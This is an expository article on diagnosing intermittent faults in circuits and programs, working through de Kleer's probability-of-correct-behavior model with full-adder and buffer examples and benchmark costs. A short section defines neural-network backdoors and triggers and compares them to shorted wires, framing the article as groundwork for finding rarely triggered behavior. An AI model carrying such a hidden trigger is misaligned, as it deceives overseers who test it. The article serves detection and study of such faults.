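# Intermittent faults in model-based diagnosis and rarely triggered behaviors in trained networks

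## Model-based diagnosis and what makes a fault intermittent

Model-based diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence for finding the broken parts of a device. A diagnostic program compares a description of how the device should work with readings from the real one. If the two disagree, the program works out which parts, if broken, could explain the difference. Engineers have applied the method to digital circuits, cars and photocopiers, and later to computer programs.

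Most of this work assumes that a broken part stays broken, so that repeating a test gives the same wrong result. A part with an intermittent fault instead works on some occasions and fails on others. De Kleer, in *Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent Faults* (2009), ranked such faults among the most common in cars and copying machines, and among the hardest to track down. Neural networks can look similar from the outside, behaving well on almost every input and badly on a rare few. How much of the older theory applies to them depends on what exactly makes a fault intermittent, and defining that precisely requires some vocabulary.

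### A full adder with one wrong reading

De Kleer's running example is the full adder, a five-gate circuit that adds three binary digits. Its inputs are a, b and ci (the carry from the previous column), and its outputs are q, the low digit of the sum, and co, the carry to the next column. The exclusive-or gate X1 outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Another exclusive-or gate, X2, combines X1's output with ci to produce q. The and-gate A1 outputs 1 when a and b are both 1, and the and-gate A2 outputs 1 when ci and X1's output are both 1. The or-gate O1 produces co, which is 1 when at least one of the and-gates outputs 1.

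Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*, give the standard formal setting. COMPS is the set of components, here {A1, A2, O1, X1, X2}. SD, the system description, holds one rule of behavior per component together with the wiring. OBS is the set of observations, meaning the known inputs and whatever outputs or internal values someone has measured. The rule for A1, whose output de Kleer labels y, is

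¬AB(A1) → (y = a ∧ b)

or in words: if A1 is not abnormal, its output is 1 exactly when a and b both are. "Abnormal" is the field's word for faulty.

Now set all three inputs to 0. A healthy adder gives co = 0, but suppose that co reads 1. If A1 is healthy it outputs 0, because both its inputs are 0. If A2 is healthy it also outputs 0, whatever X1 sends it, because its other input is the carry-in and that is 0. And a healthy O1 that receives two 0s outputs 0. So the three gates cannot all be healthy. The set {A1, A2, O1} is a conflict, which in general is any set C of components for which

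SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ C}

is inconsistent. It is also a minimal conflict, since dropping any one gate from the set removes the contradiction. X1 and X2 play no part in it.

A diagnosis is an assignment of "faulty" or "healthy" to every component that is consistent with the model and the observations. The usual shorthand lists only the faulty components, so [A1] means that A1 is faulty and the other four gates are healthy. The reading co = 1 leaves three single-fault diagnoses, [A1], [A2] and [O1]. It excludes [X1] and [X2] because the carry would have to be 0 if A1, A2 and O1 were all healthy. Of the 32 possible assignments to the five gates, the 28 that make at least one of A1, A2 and O1 faulty are consistent with the reading. Every superset of a diagnosis is also a diagnosis, so the three minimal ones represent all 28.

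That convenience depends on the kind of model. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, explains this with a two-gate circuit in which each rule specifies only what a gate does under normal conditions. This is a weak fault model, so a faulty and-gate may output anything, including the right answer. If we also knew that and-gates in this technology fail only by sticking at 0, neither A1 nor A2 could explain a carry of 1, and O1 would be the only single suspect left. Such knowledge sharpens the diagnosis, but De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1992), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, showed that once the model restricts how faulty parts behave, a superset of a diagnosis need not be a diagnosis, and the minimal diagnoses may no longer represent all the others.

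The conflicts also depend on the inputs. Suppose a and b are still 0, the carry-in is 1, and both outputs are wrong, with co reading 1 instead of 0 and q reading 0 instead of 1. A2's output now depends on X1, so the carry yields the conflict {A1, A2, O1, X1}, and the sum digit yields {X1, X2}. Any diagnosis must be a hitting set, meaning that it contains at least one member of each conflict. The minimal diagnoses are the single fault [X1] and the double faults [X2, A1], [X2, A2] and [X2, O1].

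Logic alone can't rank these diagnoses, so the next step uses probability. Let p(c) be the probability, before any reading, that component c is faulty. If components fail independently, the prior probability of a diagnosis is the product of p(c) over its faulty components and 1 − p(c) over its healthy ones. With p = 0.00001 for every gate, [X1] is about 100,000 times as probable as any of the pairs.

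### The assumption that behavior stays the same

De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, combined conflicts, diagnoses and priors in the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a program they built to handle several broken parts at once. They stated explicitly that GDE relies on the assumption that a quantity keeps its value once measured. This amounts to assuming that no component's functioning, correct or faulty, depends on the passage of time, which excludes circuits with memory and "intermittent components which spontaneously change their behavior".

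In GDE, a faulty component can still give correct outputs. An and-gate stuck at 1, for example, is right whenever both its inputs are 1. De Kleer and Williams allowed for faults that appear only on a different set of inputs, but they excluded gates that give different outputs for the same inputs at different times.

Raiman, de Kleer, Saraswat and Shirley later turned the exclusion into an axiom, which states that a component's outputs are a function of its inputs, even when it is faulty. De Kleer and colleagues point out that a component that behaves normally on all its possible inputs therefore cannot be abnormal. For an and-gate with two inputs, four correct readings, one for each combination of inputs, would prove that it is not faulty. This is the easiest way to rule out a component, but it fails if faults can be intermittent, because a faulty component may still give a correct reading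 for every input.

Researchers define "intermittent" differently. *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (2022) applies the term to any fault that does not always produce a faulty output, which includes both the stuck and-gate and a part that fails only at certain temperatures. It also objects to the axiom of Raiman and colleagues because the axiom does not allow for components with an internal state. The objection is fair, but the broad definition covers two kinds of fault that require different evidence. A tester can expose the stuck gate by trying the right inputs once, but one trial of each input is not enough for a gate whose output for the same inputs varies from day to day. Under the narrower definition, a fault that appears every time the component is used in the same way is persistent, so the stuck gate has a persistent fault and only the variable gate has an intermittent one.

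### Two numbers for an intermittent fault

De Kleer's 2009 paper defines a faulty component as one that is physically degraded, so that it will not always function correctly. Being faulty is thus a lasting condition, and misbehaving is an event that happens from time to time. The notation reflects this. The rule for an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is

¬AB(x) → [in(x, t) = 0 ≡ out(x, t) = 1]

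where the input and the output carry a time t and the abnormality does not.

Each component c therefore needs both a prior probability p(c) of being faulty and a probability g(c) of behaving correctly on a given occasion if it is faulty. De Kleer gives the example of a worn printer roller, which usually grips the paper but occasionally slips and causes a jam. The probability that a roller is worn might be 0.00001, and a worn one might malfunction on 1 use in 100, so that g = 0.99. The chance that a randomly chosen roller is worn and also slips on the next sheet is then one in ten million. The probability that a particular roller is worn changes with evidence, and may be close to 1 after a few jams. A jam in one printer does not change g, which describes how worn rollers behave, though it may help someone estimate g.

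The value of g ranges from 0, for a component that is always wrong when faulty, to 1, for one that is never wrong and so in practice not broken. De Kleer first treats a persistent fault as the case g = 0, then names two drawbacks. Setting g to 0 asserts that the faulty component misbehaves on every occasion, which is already a strong fault model and is false of the stuck and-gate. It also leaves no way to represent a single component whose fault might be either persistent or intermittent. De Kleer therefore gives the component several modes. An inverter may be healthy, stuck at 0, stuck at 1, or in an unknown state, and only the unknown state is treated as intermittent.

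De Kleer also lists the assumptions behind using a single constant g. Among others, components fail independently and have no memory, measurement is free of error, and the random process behind the fault is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. De Kleer calls none of these a fundamental obstacle and leaves their removal to future research. Stationarity is perhaps the assumption most likely to fail in real machines, since the g of a part such as a roller changes as it wears.

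Hipler and colleagues distinguish diagnosis over multiple observations, where each component is either faulty throughout or healthy throughout, from temporal diagnosis, where a component's health can change over time. A temporal diagnosis is a set of component-time pairs, so a network router can be abnormal at 9:00 and normal at 9:05. They recommend the first approach for systems such as circuits, whose components last much longer than the observation period, and the second for systems that fail often or are observed for long periods. De Kleer's scheme keeps each component's health fixed and lets only its behavior vary. This seems the better description for repair, at least for rollers, because a worn roller needs replacing even if it feeds well on some days.

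### Permanent, transient and intermittent faults

Computer engineers classify faults by how they behave over time, and they usually say "permanent" where de Kleer says "persistent". Lin and Shin, in *A Bayesian Approach to Fault Classification* (1990), define the types by active periods, in which the fault can cause errors, and benign periods, in which it cannot. A permanent fault stays active indefinitely, a transient fault is active for a while and then benign forever, and an intermittent fault alternates between the two states. Permanent faults typically come from aging, transient faults from passing disturbances in the environment, and intermittent faults from manufacturing defects such as loose connections.

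The right response depends on the type of fault. A system has to remove or bypass a module with a permanent fault. After a transient fault, it can run the failed instruction again and continue, because nothing is broken. An intermittent fault is harder to handle. Running the instruction again may well succeed, and the task may even finish before the fault returns, but the fault will return, possibly many times.

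A single failure is not enough to tell whether a fault is permanent, intermittent or transient. Repeating the operation can help narrow this down, because a success on the second try shows that the fault is not permanent, or at least that it does not show on every use. Lin and Shin describe two cases in which repetition misleads. A transient fault that stays active for a long time looks permanent, and two unrelated transient faults with the same symptom look like one recurring intermittent fault.

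In *Adaptive Bayesian Diagnosis of Intermittent Faults*, Rodríguez Gómez, Cook and colleagues (2014) tried to distinguish intermittent faults from transient and permanent ones in chip testing. They divided a test into short windows and compared a compressed signature of each window's outputs with the correct one. Whenever a window failed, they immediately ran it again. A failure followed by a correct signature means a transient or an intermittent fault. Two failures with the same wrong signature mean a permanent fault, or an intermittent one whose cause was still active on the second run. If both runs fail but the signatures differ, the cause may be an intermittent fault that several test patterns can activate, one that affects several points in the circuit, or a second transient. Since none of these outcomes is unique to intermittent faults, they also used the number of failing windows and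 a Bayesian classifier, and with these they identified intermittent faults with a probability of more than 98 percent.

Even that assumes the fault will appear in the laboratory. Some faults occur only under the heat, voltage or vibration of the place where the device normally runs. *Intermittent and Transient Fault Diagnosis on Sparse Code Signatures* (Kochte, Dalirsani and colleagues, 2015) notes that repeating the test elsewhere may never reproduce them. The part then comes back from the workshop labeled "no-trouble-found". Chance can have the same effect. A worn roller with g = 0.99 feeds a hundred sheets without a jam more than a third of the time.

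Intermittent faults are a current problem in data centers. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes defective processors that passed their factory tests and sometimes compute a wrong result without a crash or error message. Such chips turn up in data centers at least ten times as often as published industry targets allow. A defective chip produces errors repeatedly, but not every time it runs the same workload, because its internal state, voltage, frequency and temperature differ from run to run.

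### Where intermittency comes from

If temperature and voltage determine when a chip fails, the fault may look random only to someone who isn't recording those conditions. De Kleer distinguishes this apparent intermittency, which disappears when one models the system in more detail, from intermittency caused by a physical process that is random at every level of detail.

De Kleer's example of an apparently intermittent fault is a pair of wires that have shorted together, so that a gate seems to work only some of the time. In the full adder, suppose the wire carrying A1's output touches the wire carrying the carry-in. Kamal (1972), in *Diagnosis of Intermittent Faults in Digital Systems*, explains that in the circuit technology of the time two shorted lines took a common value, roughly the logical "and" of the two signals. If a and b are both 1, A1 should output 1, but its wire reads 1 only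 when the carry-in is also 1, and reads 0 when the carry-in is 0. Anyone who watches only A1's two inputs sees the same pair of 1s sometimes produce the right output and sometimes the wrong one. A1 is healthy, but the system description can't represent the short because it assumes that gates can break and wires can't, which Bertossi rightly calls a modeling choice.

A short can make the cause of a circuit's behavior even harder to find. In another of Kamal's examples, shorting one pair of lines gives memory to a circuit that had none. Its output then depends on earlier inputs as well as present ones, so a complete record of the present inputs would not explain its behavior either.

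When the hidden condition is known, the fault model can include it. Rodríguez Gómez and colleagues use a conditional stuck-at fault, in which a line sticks at 0 or 1 if, and only if, a stated condition holds. One such condition is a power droop, in which many neighboring points in the circuit switch in the same direction at once and the local voltage sags. Described this way, the fault is fully deterministic, and all that varies is whether its condition is met. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on detecting defective processors, likewise distinguishes permanent faults whose errors depend on the order of the signals reaching the circuit from those whose errors also depend on the signals' speed. Both kinds of defect are always present but may cause errors only occasionally, and the second kind is also affected by heat and noise in the power supply.

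De Kleer's own method addresses the other source of intermittency, physical processes that are random however closely one looks. The worn roller may not belong there, since a model that included the weight of the paper, the humidity and the exact pattern of wear might well predict most of the slips. In practice nobody builds that model, and the distinction hardly affects the arithmetic as long as the hidden conditions vary more or less at random from one use to the next. It matters a great deal when they do not vary. A technician who tests the shorted adder with a and b at 1 will see A1 pass every time if the carry-in is always 1, and fail every time if it is always 0. The apparent g for this gate is the share of tests in which the carry-in was 1, so it depends on the testing as much as on the gate.

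Debugging tools need models of intermittent faults even though programs have no parts that wear out. Abreu and van Gemund (2009), in *Diagnosing Intermittent Faults Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give two reasons. The first is that the behavior of concurrent programs can depend on timing. The second, which they find more compelling, is abstraction. Their method records which components took part in each run and whether the run passed or failed, but discards the values the components computed. For example, a line of code that divides by the length of a list fails only when the list is empty. The line therefore appears in many runs that pass and a few that fail, and the record omits the list lengths that would explain the difference.

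Abreu and van Gemund examined a version of the file-compression program gzip that had 5,680 components, two of them faulty. Of 210 test cases, 12 failed. At least one faulty component took part in 28 runs, and 16 of those runs passed. The faults therefore appear intermittent, even though every line of the code may do the same thing each time it gets the same data. A weak fault model is consistent with this because it allows a faulty component any behavior, but Abreu and van Gemund report that it diagnoses such programs less well than a model with an explicit g. The value of g is rarely known beforehand, so they estimate it from the runs.

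### Early work on intermittent faults

The formal study of these faults began in circuit testing. In a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, Kamal found just one earlier paper on the subject, which was mostly about determining whether a circuit had a single given intermittent fault. Kamal's procedure repeatedly applies tests that would expose a fault if it were permanent. It stops when a test fails, or when enough tests have passed to judge the circuit sound under a statistical rule. Permanent faults are a special case. Designing the best experiment for detecting a fault is an integer programming problem, a standard but laborious kind of optimization. Kamal found no way to design the best experiment for locating a fault except an impossibly long enumeration, and settled for rules of thumb.

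The procedure assumes that the circuit has at most one fault, that the fault is either fully present or fully absent during any one test, and that faults are "signal independent", meaning their presence does not depend on the values traveling through the circuit. The last assumption makes simply repeating tests a sensible strategy. It also excludes the shorted adder, whose faulty behavior depends on the signal on the neighboring wire.

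Koren and Kohavi (1977), in *Diagnosis of Intermittent Faults in Combinational Networks*, objected that existing methods did not produce the shortest possible experiment and missed a complete diagnosis even when one was available. They still considered only single faults, but used dynamic programming to build the best sequence of tests from the best shorter sequences. *Testing for Single Intermittent Failures in Combinational Circuits* (1980) instead drew the test inputs at random, with probabilities chosen to make detection as likely as possible.

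Another tradition deals with discrete-event systems, machines described as moving between states through distinct events, such as a valve opening or a pump starting. De Kleer cites a 2002 treatment of intermittent faults in such systems by Contant, Lafortune and Teneketzis, in which a fault is an event that a later event resets, after which the fault may occur again. Usually no sensor registers either event directly, so the diagnostician has to infer from the visible events whether a fault has ever occurred and, since it may have been reset, whether it is present now. In 2009, de Kleer wrote that there had still been relatively little work on intermittent faults within model-based diagnosis itself.

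### Terms for neural networks

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that fix this arithmetic are its weights. Training adjusts them over many examples, and afterwards they normally stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes, and they change with every input. A backdoor is a hidden behavior trained into a network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular feature or condition, such as a certain phrase in a text or a small patch in the corner of a picture. Because the weights are as constant as the wiring of a circuit, a backdoor is more like the two shorted wires than a roller that slips at random.

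## Why a correct reading proves little about an intermittent fault

GDE narrows down the faulty components by finding contradictions. For example, a wrong carry from the full adder rules out every diagnosis in which A1, A2 and O1 are all healthy. But a device with an intermittent fault gives mostly correct readings, and a correct reading contradicts no diagnosis if it is the only one taken at that time. Such readings provide only statistical evidence, which builds up slowly.

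### What correct readings can rule out

Under a weak fault model, a wrong value of A1's output y proves that A1 is abnormal, but a correct value doesn't show whether A1 is healthy or faulty. De Kleer and colleagues point out that GDE can't distinguish these two cases by logic and has to rank them by probability.

They also describe a program called TRIAL that uses a stricter rule, under which a component is abnormal if and only if it is misbehaving on its present inputs. Suppose a 0 enters two inverters in a row and a 0 comes out, as it should. If just one inverter were misbehaving, the output would be 1, so either both are normal or both are abnormal, and each is an "alibi" for the other. Correct readings are informative under this rule only because "abnormal" now means misbehaving at this moment, so the rule doesn't help someone decide whether to replace a worn roller that happens to be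 gripping.

Even with a weak fault model, a correct reading can rule out a diagnosis if another reading is wrong. De Kleer and Williams show this with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Both adders use the output of one multiplier, M2, which should be 6. Both adders should output 12, but the first outputs 10 and the second outputs 12. If M2 were the only faulty part, it would have had to send 4 to the first adder. The second adder would also have received 4 and output 10. Its correct output of 12 therefore rules out M2 as the only faulty part.

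This argument needs both readings to reflect the same output from M2, which follows from GDE's assumption that measured quantities keep their values. The axiom of Raiman, de Kleer, Saraswat and Shirley is a less restrictive guarantee. It comes from "Characterizing Non-Intermittent Faults", a paper in AAAI's *Proceedings of the Ninth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991). Kalech, Stern and Lazebnik (2021), in *Minimal Cardinality Diagnosis in Problems with Multiple Observations*, write it as follows: for each component c there is some function F such that

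F(in(c, t)) = out(c, t) for every observation time t.

Nobody needs to know what F is, only that there is one.

In the full adder, suppose that on Monday all three inputs are 0 and the carry reads 1. On Tuesday the technician applies the same inputs and measures A1's output, y, which is 0, the correct value. If A1's fault is persistent, y must also have been 0 on Monday, so A1 sent O1 the right value and didn't cause the wrong carry. The conflict shrinks from {A1, A2, O1} to {A2, O1}, and one correct reading has ruled out the single-fault diagnosis [A1], although A1 may still be faulty alongside another gate. De Kleer writes that this reading has no consequence in the conventional framework because it agrees with the prediction. That seems to be a mistake, because it overlooks the smaller conflict.

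If A1's fault may be intermittent, Tuesday's 0 no longer implies anything about Monday. A1 could have output a 1 on Monday and a 0 on Tuesday. All three single-fault diagnoses would remain consistent even after a thousand correct readings.

For intermittent faults under a weak fault model, one program by Kalech and colleagues diagnoses each occasion separately, then forms every union of one diagnosis per occasion. If all the readings on an occasion are correct, the smallest diagnosis is that nothing is broken. This adds nothing to any union, so the program can skip that occasion. In their experiments on simulated circuits, the program ran faster when the faulty gates failed less often, because it could skip more occasions. They also define a version in which the ways a component can fail are known. This doesn't bring the contradictions back, since a component may follow a fault mode on one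 occasion and its healthy mode on the next.

The difficulty arises because the technician reads different wires at different times. If the technician had recorded y at the moment the carry went wrong, a correct y would have shown that A1 did not cause that error, even if faults can be intermittent. De Kleer rules this out by assuming that only one variable can be observed at a time.

### The update with g

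Let D be a diagnosis and let x = v mean that the variable x reads v at time t. De Kleer updates the probability of D by Bayes' rule:

pₜ(D | x = v) = α · pₜ(x = v | D) · pₜ₋₁(D)

The last factor is the probability of D before the reading. The middle factor is the probability of the reading if D is true, and α is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the diagnoses add up to 1.

In the older framework the middle factor is 0 if the reading contradicts D and 1 if D predicts it. If D does neither, the usual choice is to treat all possible values as equally likely, which for a digital signal means ½. For an intermittent fault, g replaces that guess. Consider the diagnosis that c is the only faulty component. The inputs are known and every other component is healthy, so a reading can be uncertain only if it depends on c. With probability g, c behaves correctly and the reading has its correct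 value. With probability 1 − g, c misbehaves and the reading is wrong. This gives four cases for the factor that multiplies the probability of [c]:

| Reading | c can influence it | c cannot influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | g | 1 |
| Incorrect | 1 − g | 0 |

Take the full adder again with all inputs at 0, equal priors for the five gates and g = 0.9 for each. The wrong carry multiplies the probabilities of [X1] and [X2] by 0, since neither gate can affect the carry on these inputs, and the probabilities of the other three by 0.1. Normalizing then gives each of those three a probability of 1/3.

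Now the technician reads y repeatedly and it is always 0. The diagnoses [A2] and [O1] both predict this, so their factor is 1, while [A1] picks up a factor of 0.9 each time. After n correct readings,

p([A1]) = 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 2).

With g = 0.9, this probability falls from 0.333 to 0.310 after one reading and to 0.148 after ten. With g = 0.99, ten readings would lower it only to 0.311, about as far as one reading does with g = 0.9. The probabilities for A2 and O1 rise equally, to 0.426 each after ten readings with g = 0.9. More correct readings of y would bring both closer to ½ but could not distinguish between them, so at some point it becomes more useful to read A2's output instead.

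A single wrong reading has a much larger effect and can end the search. If y ever reads 1, [A2] and [O1] are multiplied by 0, which leaves A1 with all the probability if there is only one fault.

When O1 is the faulty gate, the outputs of A1 and A2 are always correct, and another wrong carry would fit a fault in A1, A2 or O1 equally well. O1 can therefore be identified only by elimination. After k correct readings at each and-gate, the probability that O1 is faulty is 1/(1 + 2 · 0.9ᵏ). This takes 55 readings in total to pass 0.9 and about 100 to pass 0.99, and it never reaches 1. Faults in A1 and A2 usually produce a wrong reading sooner. In de Kleer's simulation of the adder, with every fault equally likely and a 10 percent risk of misdiagnosis permitted, diagnosis took an average of 22.2 readings.

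The program measures the wire whose reading is expected to leave the lowest entropy, H = −Σ p(D) log p(D). Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across the diagnoses, and it is 0 when one diagnosis has probability 1. For three equally likely suspects, H is 1.58 bits. If the fault were persistent, one correct reading of y would eliminate A1 and cut H to 1 bit. When the fault is intermittent, the program alternates between the outputs of A2 and A1, and H is still 1.55 bits after nine correct readings.

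Some knowledge of how gates fail can speed this up. If A1 may be stuck at 1, stuck at 0 or intermittent, a single reading of 0 permanently rules out stuck at 1, but the probability of the intermittent mode still falls by only a factor of g.

When a diagnosis includes two faulty gates, the calculation has to cover every combination of right and wrong behavior. Suppose that A1 and O1 are both faulty, all inputs are 0 and the carry correctly reads 0. Either both gates behaved correctly, which has probability 0.81, or both misbehaved, which has probability 0.01. In the second case, A1 sent a 1, and O1, which should have passed it on, output a 0. The factor for [A1, O1] is therefore 0.82. A diagnosis with k faulty components has 2ᵏ such combinations, so the work grows quickly with k, though not with the size of the circuit.

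### Readings that a component cannot influence

To find out whether a component can influence a reading, de Kleer replaces its rule with the opposite, so that it outputs 1 where it should output 0 and vice versa, and checks whether the predicted reading changes. With all inputs at 0, reversing A1, A2 or O1 would change the carry, but reversing X1 or X2 would not, which is also why neither X1 nor X2 is in the conflict. A correct carry on these inputs is therefore mild evidence in favor of A1, A2 and O1 and no evidence about X1 or X2.

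Whether a component can influence a reading depends on the inputs as well as the wiring. In another of de Kleer's examples, components A and B each feed an and-gate C, and both send it a 0. If A alone goes wrong and sends a 1, C still outputs 0 because B still sends a 0. The same is true if B alone goes wrong. A correct output of 0 is therefore evidence that C is working, but it has no bearing on whether A or B alone is faulty.

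This matters if the technician tests on inputs other than those that produced the symptom. Suppose the adder wrongly output a carry of 1 with a and b at 0 and the carry-in at 1. X1 can affect the carry on these inputs, so A1, A2, O1 and X1 are all suspects, each with probability ¼. The technician then sets the carry-in to 0 and reads 20 correct carries. Before normalization, each reading multiplies the probabilities of A1, A2 and O1 by 0.9 and leaves X1's unchanged, so X1's probability rises to 1/(1 + 3 · 0.9²⁰), or 73 percent. The inference is valid, but none of the 20 tests could have exposed a fault in X1. Its high probability depends entirely on the value of g assumed for the other three gates.

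When inputs vary, finding the most informative wire over all possible inputs would take too much computation. De Kleer's program instead reads a wire next to one of the remaining suspects, where no other gate can hide an error.

### How many readings it takes

The cost is easiest to see with two buffers in a row. A buffer is a component that should simply pass on its input. The output of the second buffer, B, was wrong once, and either A or B is intermittent, with equal probability. Only the wire between them can provide further information. If B is the faulty one, that wire always reads correctly, and after n readings

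p([A]) = gⁿ / (gⁿ + 1) and p([B]) = 1 / (gⁿ + 1).

The technician will blame B, and the risk of being wrong is p([A]). To bring this down to a permitted level e takes about

n ≈ ln(e) / ln(g)

correct readings. For a 1 percent risk the numbers are:

| A faulty buffer misbehaves | g | Correct readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.9 | 44 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.99 | about 458 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.999 | about 4,600 |
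| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | about 4.6 million |

When g is close to 1, n is roughly 4.6 divided by the failure rate, so a fault that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many readings. Making the permitted risk ten times smaller, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, increases n by only half.

The third row is a realistic case. De Kleer, Kuhn and colleagues (2009), in *Continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities*, give the example of a printer that leaves one page in 1,000 blank, a fault rare enough to be very hard to isolate but too frequent to accept. If the fault had only two possible causes, ruling out the first would take about 4,600 sheets.

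If A is the faulty buffer, its first wrong output proves it, which takes ten readings on average when g = 0.9. But A has a 1 percent chance of behaving correctly 44 times in a row, in which case the technician wrongly replaces B. More readings make this mistake less likely but cannot rule it out.

In de Kleer's simulations with up to ten buffers, the number of measurements needed to find the fault rose roughly with the logarithm of the chain's length. The number grows slowly because a correct reading halfway along a chain multiplies the probability that each buffer before that point is faulty by g, so one reading makes all of them less suspect.

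### Costs on benchmark circuits

De Kleer also tested the method on four circuits from ISCAS85, a widely used benchmark set. The simulations covered every possible single fault, with two runs per gate, one for a 1 that turned into a 0 and one for the reverse. For each fault, the program found a fixed set of inputs on which the fault produces a wrong output, then looked for the faulty gate by probing internal wires. All faults were equally likely beforehand, and g was 0.9. The table gives the average number of probes, with the share of wrong diagnoses in brackets.

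| Circuit | Gates | Persistent fault | Intermittent, 10% error permitted | Intermittent, 1% error permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c17 | 6 | 2.7 | 29 (7%) | 45 (0.5%) |
| c432 | 160 | 5.5 | 94 (8%) | 119 (3%) |
| c499 | 201 | 5.4 | 106 (9%) | 126 (4%) |
| c880 | 384 | 5.3 | 79 (9%) | 104 (2%) |

With 10 percent error permitted, diagnosing an intermittent fault took between 11 and 20 times as many probes as diagnosing a persistent one. Circuit size mattered much less. The largest circuit, c880, has more than twice as many gates as c432 but took fewer probes to diagnose.

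Lowering the permitted error from 10 percent to 1 percent added 16 to 25 probes. The two-buffer formula gives a similar figure, since reducing a suspect's odds by another factor of ten takes about 22 correct readings (ln(10)/−ln(0.9)).

The last column shows error rates of 2 to 4 percent on the three larger circuits, above the permitted 1 percent. De Kleer expects some deviation because of the structure of each circuit and the random numbers in the simulation. But c499 had about 400 runs, so 4 percent means roughly 16 wrong diagnoses where the threshold allows 4, which is a lot to attribute to chance. The program was probably stopping a little too early on these circuits. If so, reaching 1 percent error would take more measurements than the table shows.

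The simulations were also easier than most repair jobs, because a faulty gate misbehaved often, one time in ten, and the inputs stayed fixed at values that let the fault show. If the number of probes grows with g as it does for two buffers, a circuit like c432 would need around 1,000 probes at g = 0.99.

### The eight assumptions

De Kleer states eight assumptions behind these results:

1. There is one observed variable at each instant.
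2. All inputs are always known, though they change over time.
3. Diagnosis starts from an observation of a faulty output.
4. No component has memory or stores energy.
5. Measurements are free of error.
6. Measuring does not change the system.
7. Components fail independently.
8. The random process behind the fault is stationary.

The method seems to depend most on the third, the seventh and the eighth.

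The failure observed at the start makes elimination possible. It rules out the hypothesis that nothing is broken, so the suspects share all the probability, and whatever A loses, B gains. Without an observed failure, nearly all the probability a suspect loses goes to the hypothesis that nothing is broken. Suppose a printer has never jammed, and its roller has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being worn and a g of 0.99. After 458 good sheets, the chance that the roller is worn falls to about 1 in ten million. Both chances are too small to justify acting, and no other part has become more suspect.

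When no failure has been observed, the task is detection, which has a different stopping rule. *Model and Random-Testing Properties of Intermittent Faults in Combinational Circuits* uses the escape probability, the chance that a fault stays hidden throughout the test. For a worn roller tested on 458 sheets, this is 0.99⁴⁵⁸, or 1 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for the two buffers, but it gives only a limit on how often a worn roller would pass such a test.

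A technician can concentrate on single faults when components fail independently. If two buffers, A and B, each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, a double fault is improbable enough to ignore. But if a bad power supply can damage both at once, a double fault is no longer negligible. A technician who still assumed a single fault would replace A after a wrong reading from it and stop, leaving B broken.

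The term gⁿ also requires independence between one occasion and the next, which is not on the list. Stationarity doesn't guarantee this, because a fault can have a constant long-run failure rate and still produce errors in clusters. Such clustering is normal in computer hardware. *Characterizing the Impact of Intermittent Hardware Faults on Programs* (Rashid, Pattabiraman and Gopalakrishnan, 2014) describes intermittent hardware errors as bursts in the same physical location.

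Suppose that buffer A, when faulty, is wrong 10 percent of the time, but in bursts that last 100 readings on average, with quiet periods of about 900 readings in between. Someone who starts reading at a random moment would see 44 correct values in a row about 86 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if the errors were independent. The 44 correct readings should therefore lower the probability that A is faulty only from 50 to 46 percent. Bursts can also help a technician who probes A immediately after the failure, because the burst is probably still in progress. A correct reading at that moment is strong evidence that B is at fault.

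Whether the meter makes errors matters most when a wrong reading follows many correct ones. Suppose A gives 44 correct readings, which lowers the probability that it is faulty to 1 percent, and then gives a wrong one. If the meter is perfect, A is certainly faulty. But if the meter misreads once in 1,000 measurements, A and B are about equally likely to be faulty, because a misreading explains the result roughly as well as a fault that didn't appear in the first 44 readings.

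Stationarity fails whenever the conditions behind the fault change between the failure and the test, as with the no-trouble-found parts that Kochte and colleagues describe. On the test bench, the g of such a component is effectively 1, so a correct reading should leave the probability that it is faulty unchanged. A technician who still assumes g = 0.9 will calculate, after 44 correct readings, a 99 percent probability that A is sound, although A and B are still equally likely to be at fault.

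## Estimating how often each component fails from many runs

The calculations so far used a known value of g. A manufacturer can often estimate how likely a part is to be faulty, but de Kleer notes that g typically varies widely. A diagnostic program therefore usually has to estimate g from the same readings it uses to find the fault.

### Counting for a single fault

If only one component is faulty, the program can estimate g by counting. De Kleer's version keeps two counts for each component c. B(c) is the number of wrong readings for which c must be to blame if it is the faulty one. G(c) is the number of correct readings that c could have made wrong. The estimate is

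g(c) = G(c) / (G(c) + B(c)),

and the program uses 0.5 as long as either count is 0. Readings that c cannot influence leave both counts unchanged.

In the full adder, the wrong carry sets B to 1 for A1, A2 and O1. The first correct reading of A1's output then gives A1 an estimated g of 1/2, which halves its probability before normalization. The second correct reading multiplies that probability by 2/3, the third by 3/4, and so on. After k correct readings the product of these factors is 1/(k + 1), whereas a known g of 0.9 would give 0.9ᵏ. If g is 0.9, the learned estimate therefore makes A1's unnormalized probability too low for the first 33 readings and too high after that.

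In the two-buffer example, a technician who learns g this way and permits a 10 percent risk would blame buffer B after only 8 correct readings of A. But if A is faulty with g = 0.9, it has a 43 percent chance of passing 8 readings. With a permitted risk of 1 percent, the technician would need 98 correct readings instead of 44. A fair comparison has to hold the actual error rate fixed. When de Kleer did this, he found that learning g raised the average number of readings needed to diagnose the full adder from 22 to 39. He also warns that the starting values of g strongly affect this number.

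Part of the trouble is that diagnosis starts only after a failure, so B is 1 before the first test, and the early estimates of g are too low for any rare fault. A buffer that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 98 readings about 91 percent of the time. Including the correct outputs from before the failure would help, but that requires a program that monitors the machine continuously.

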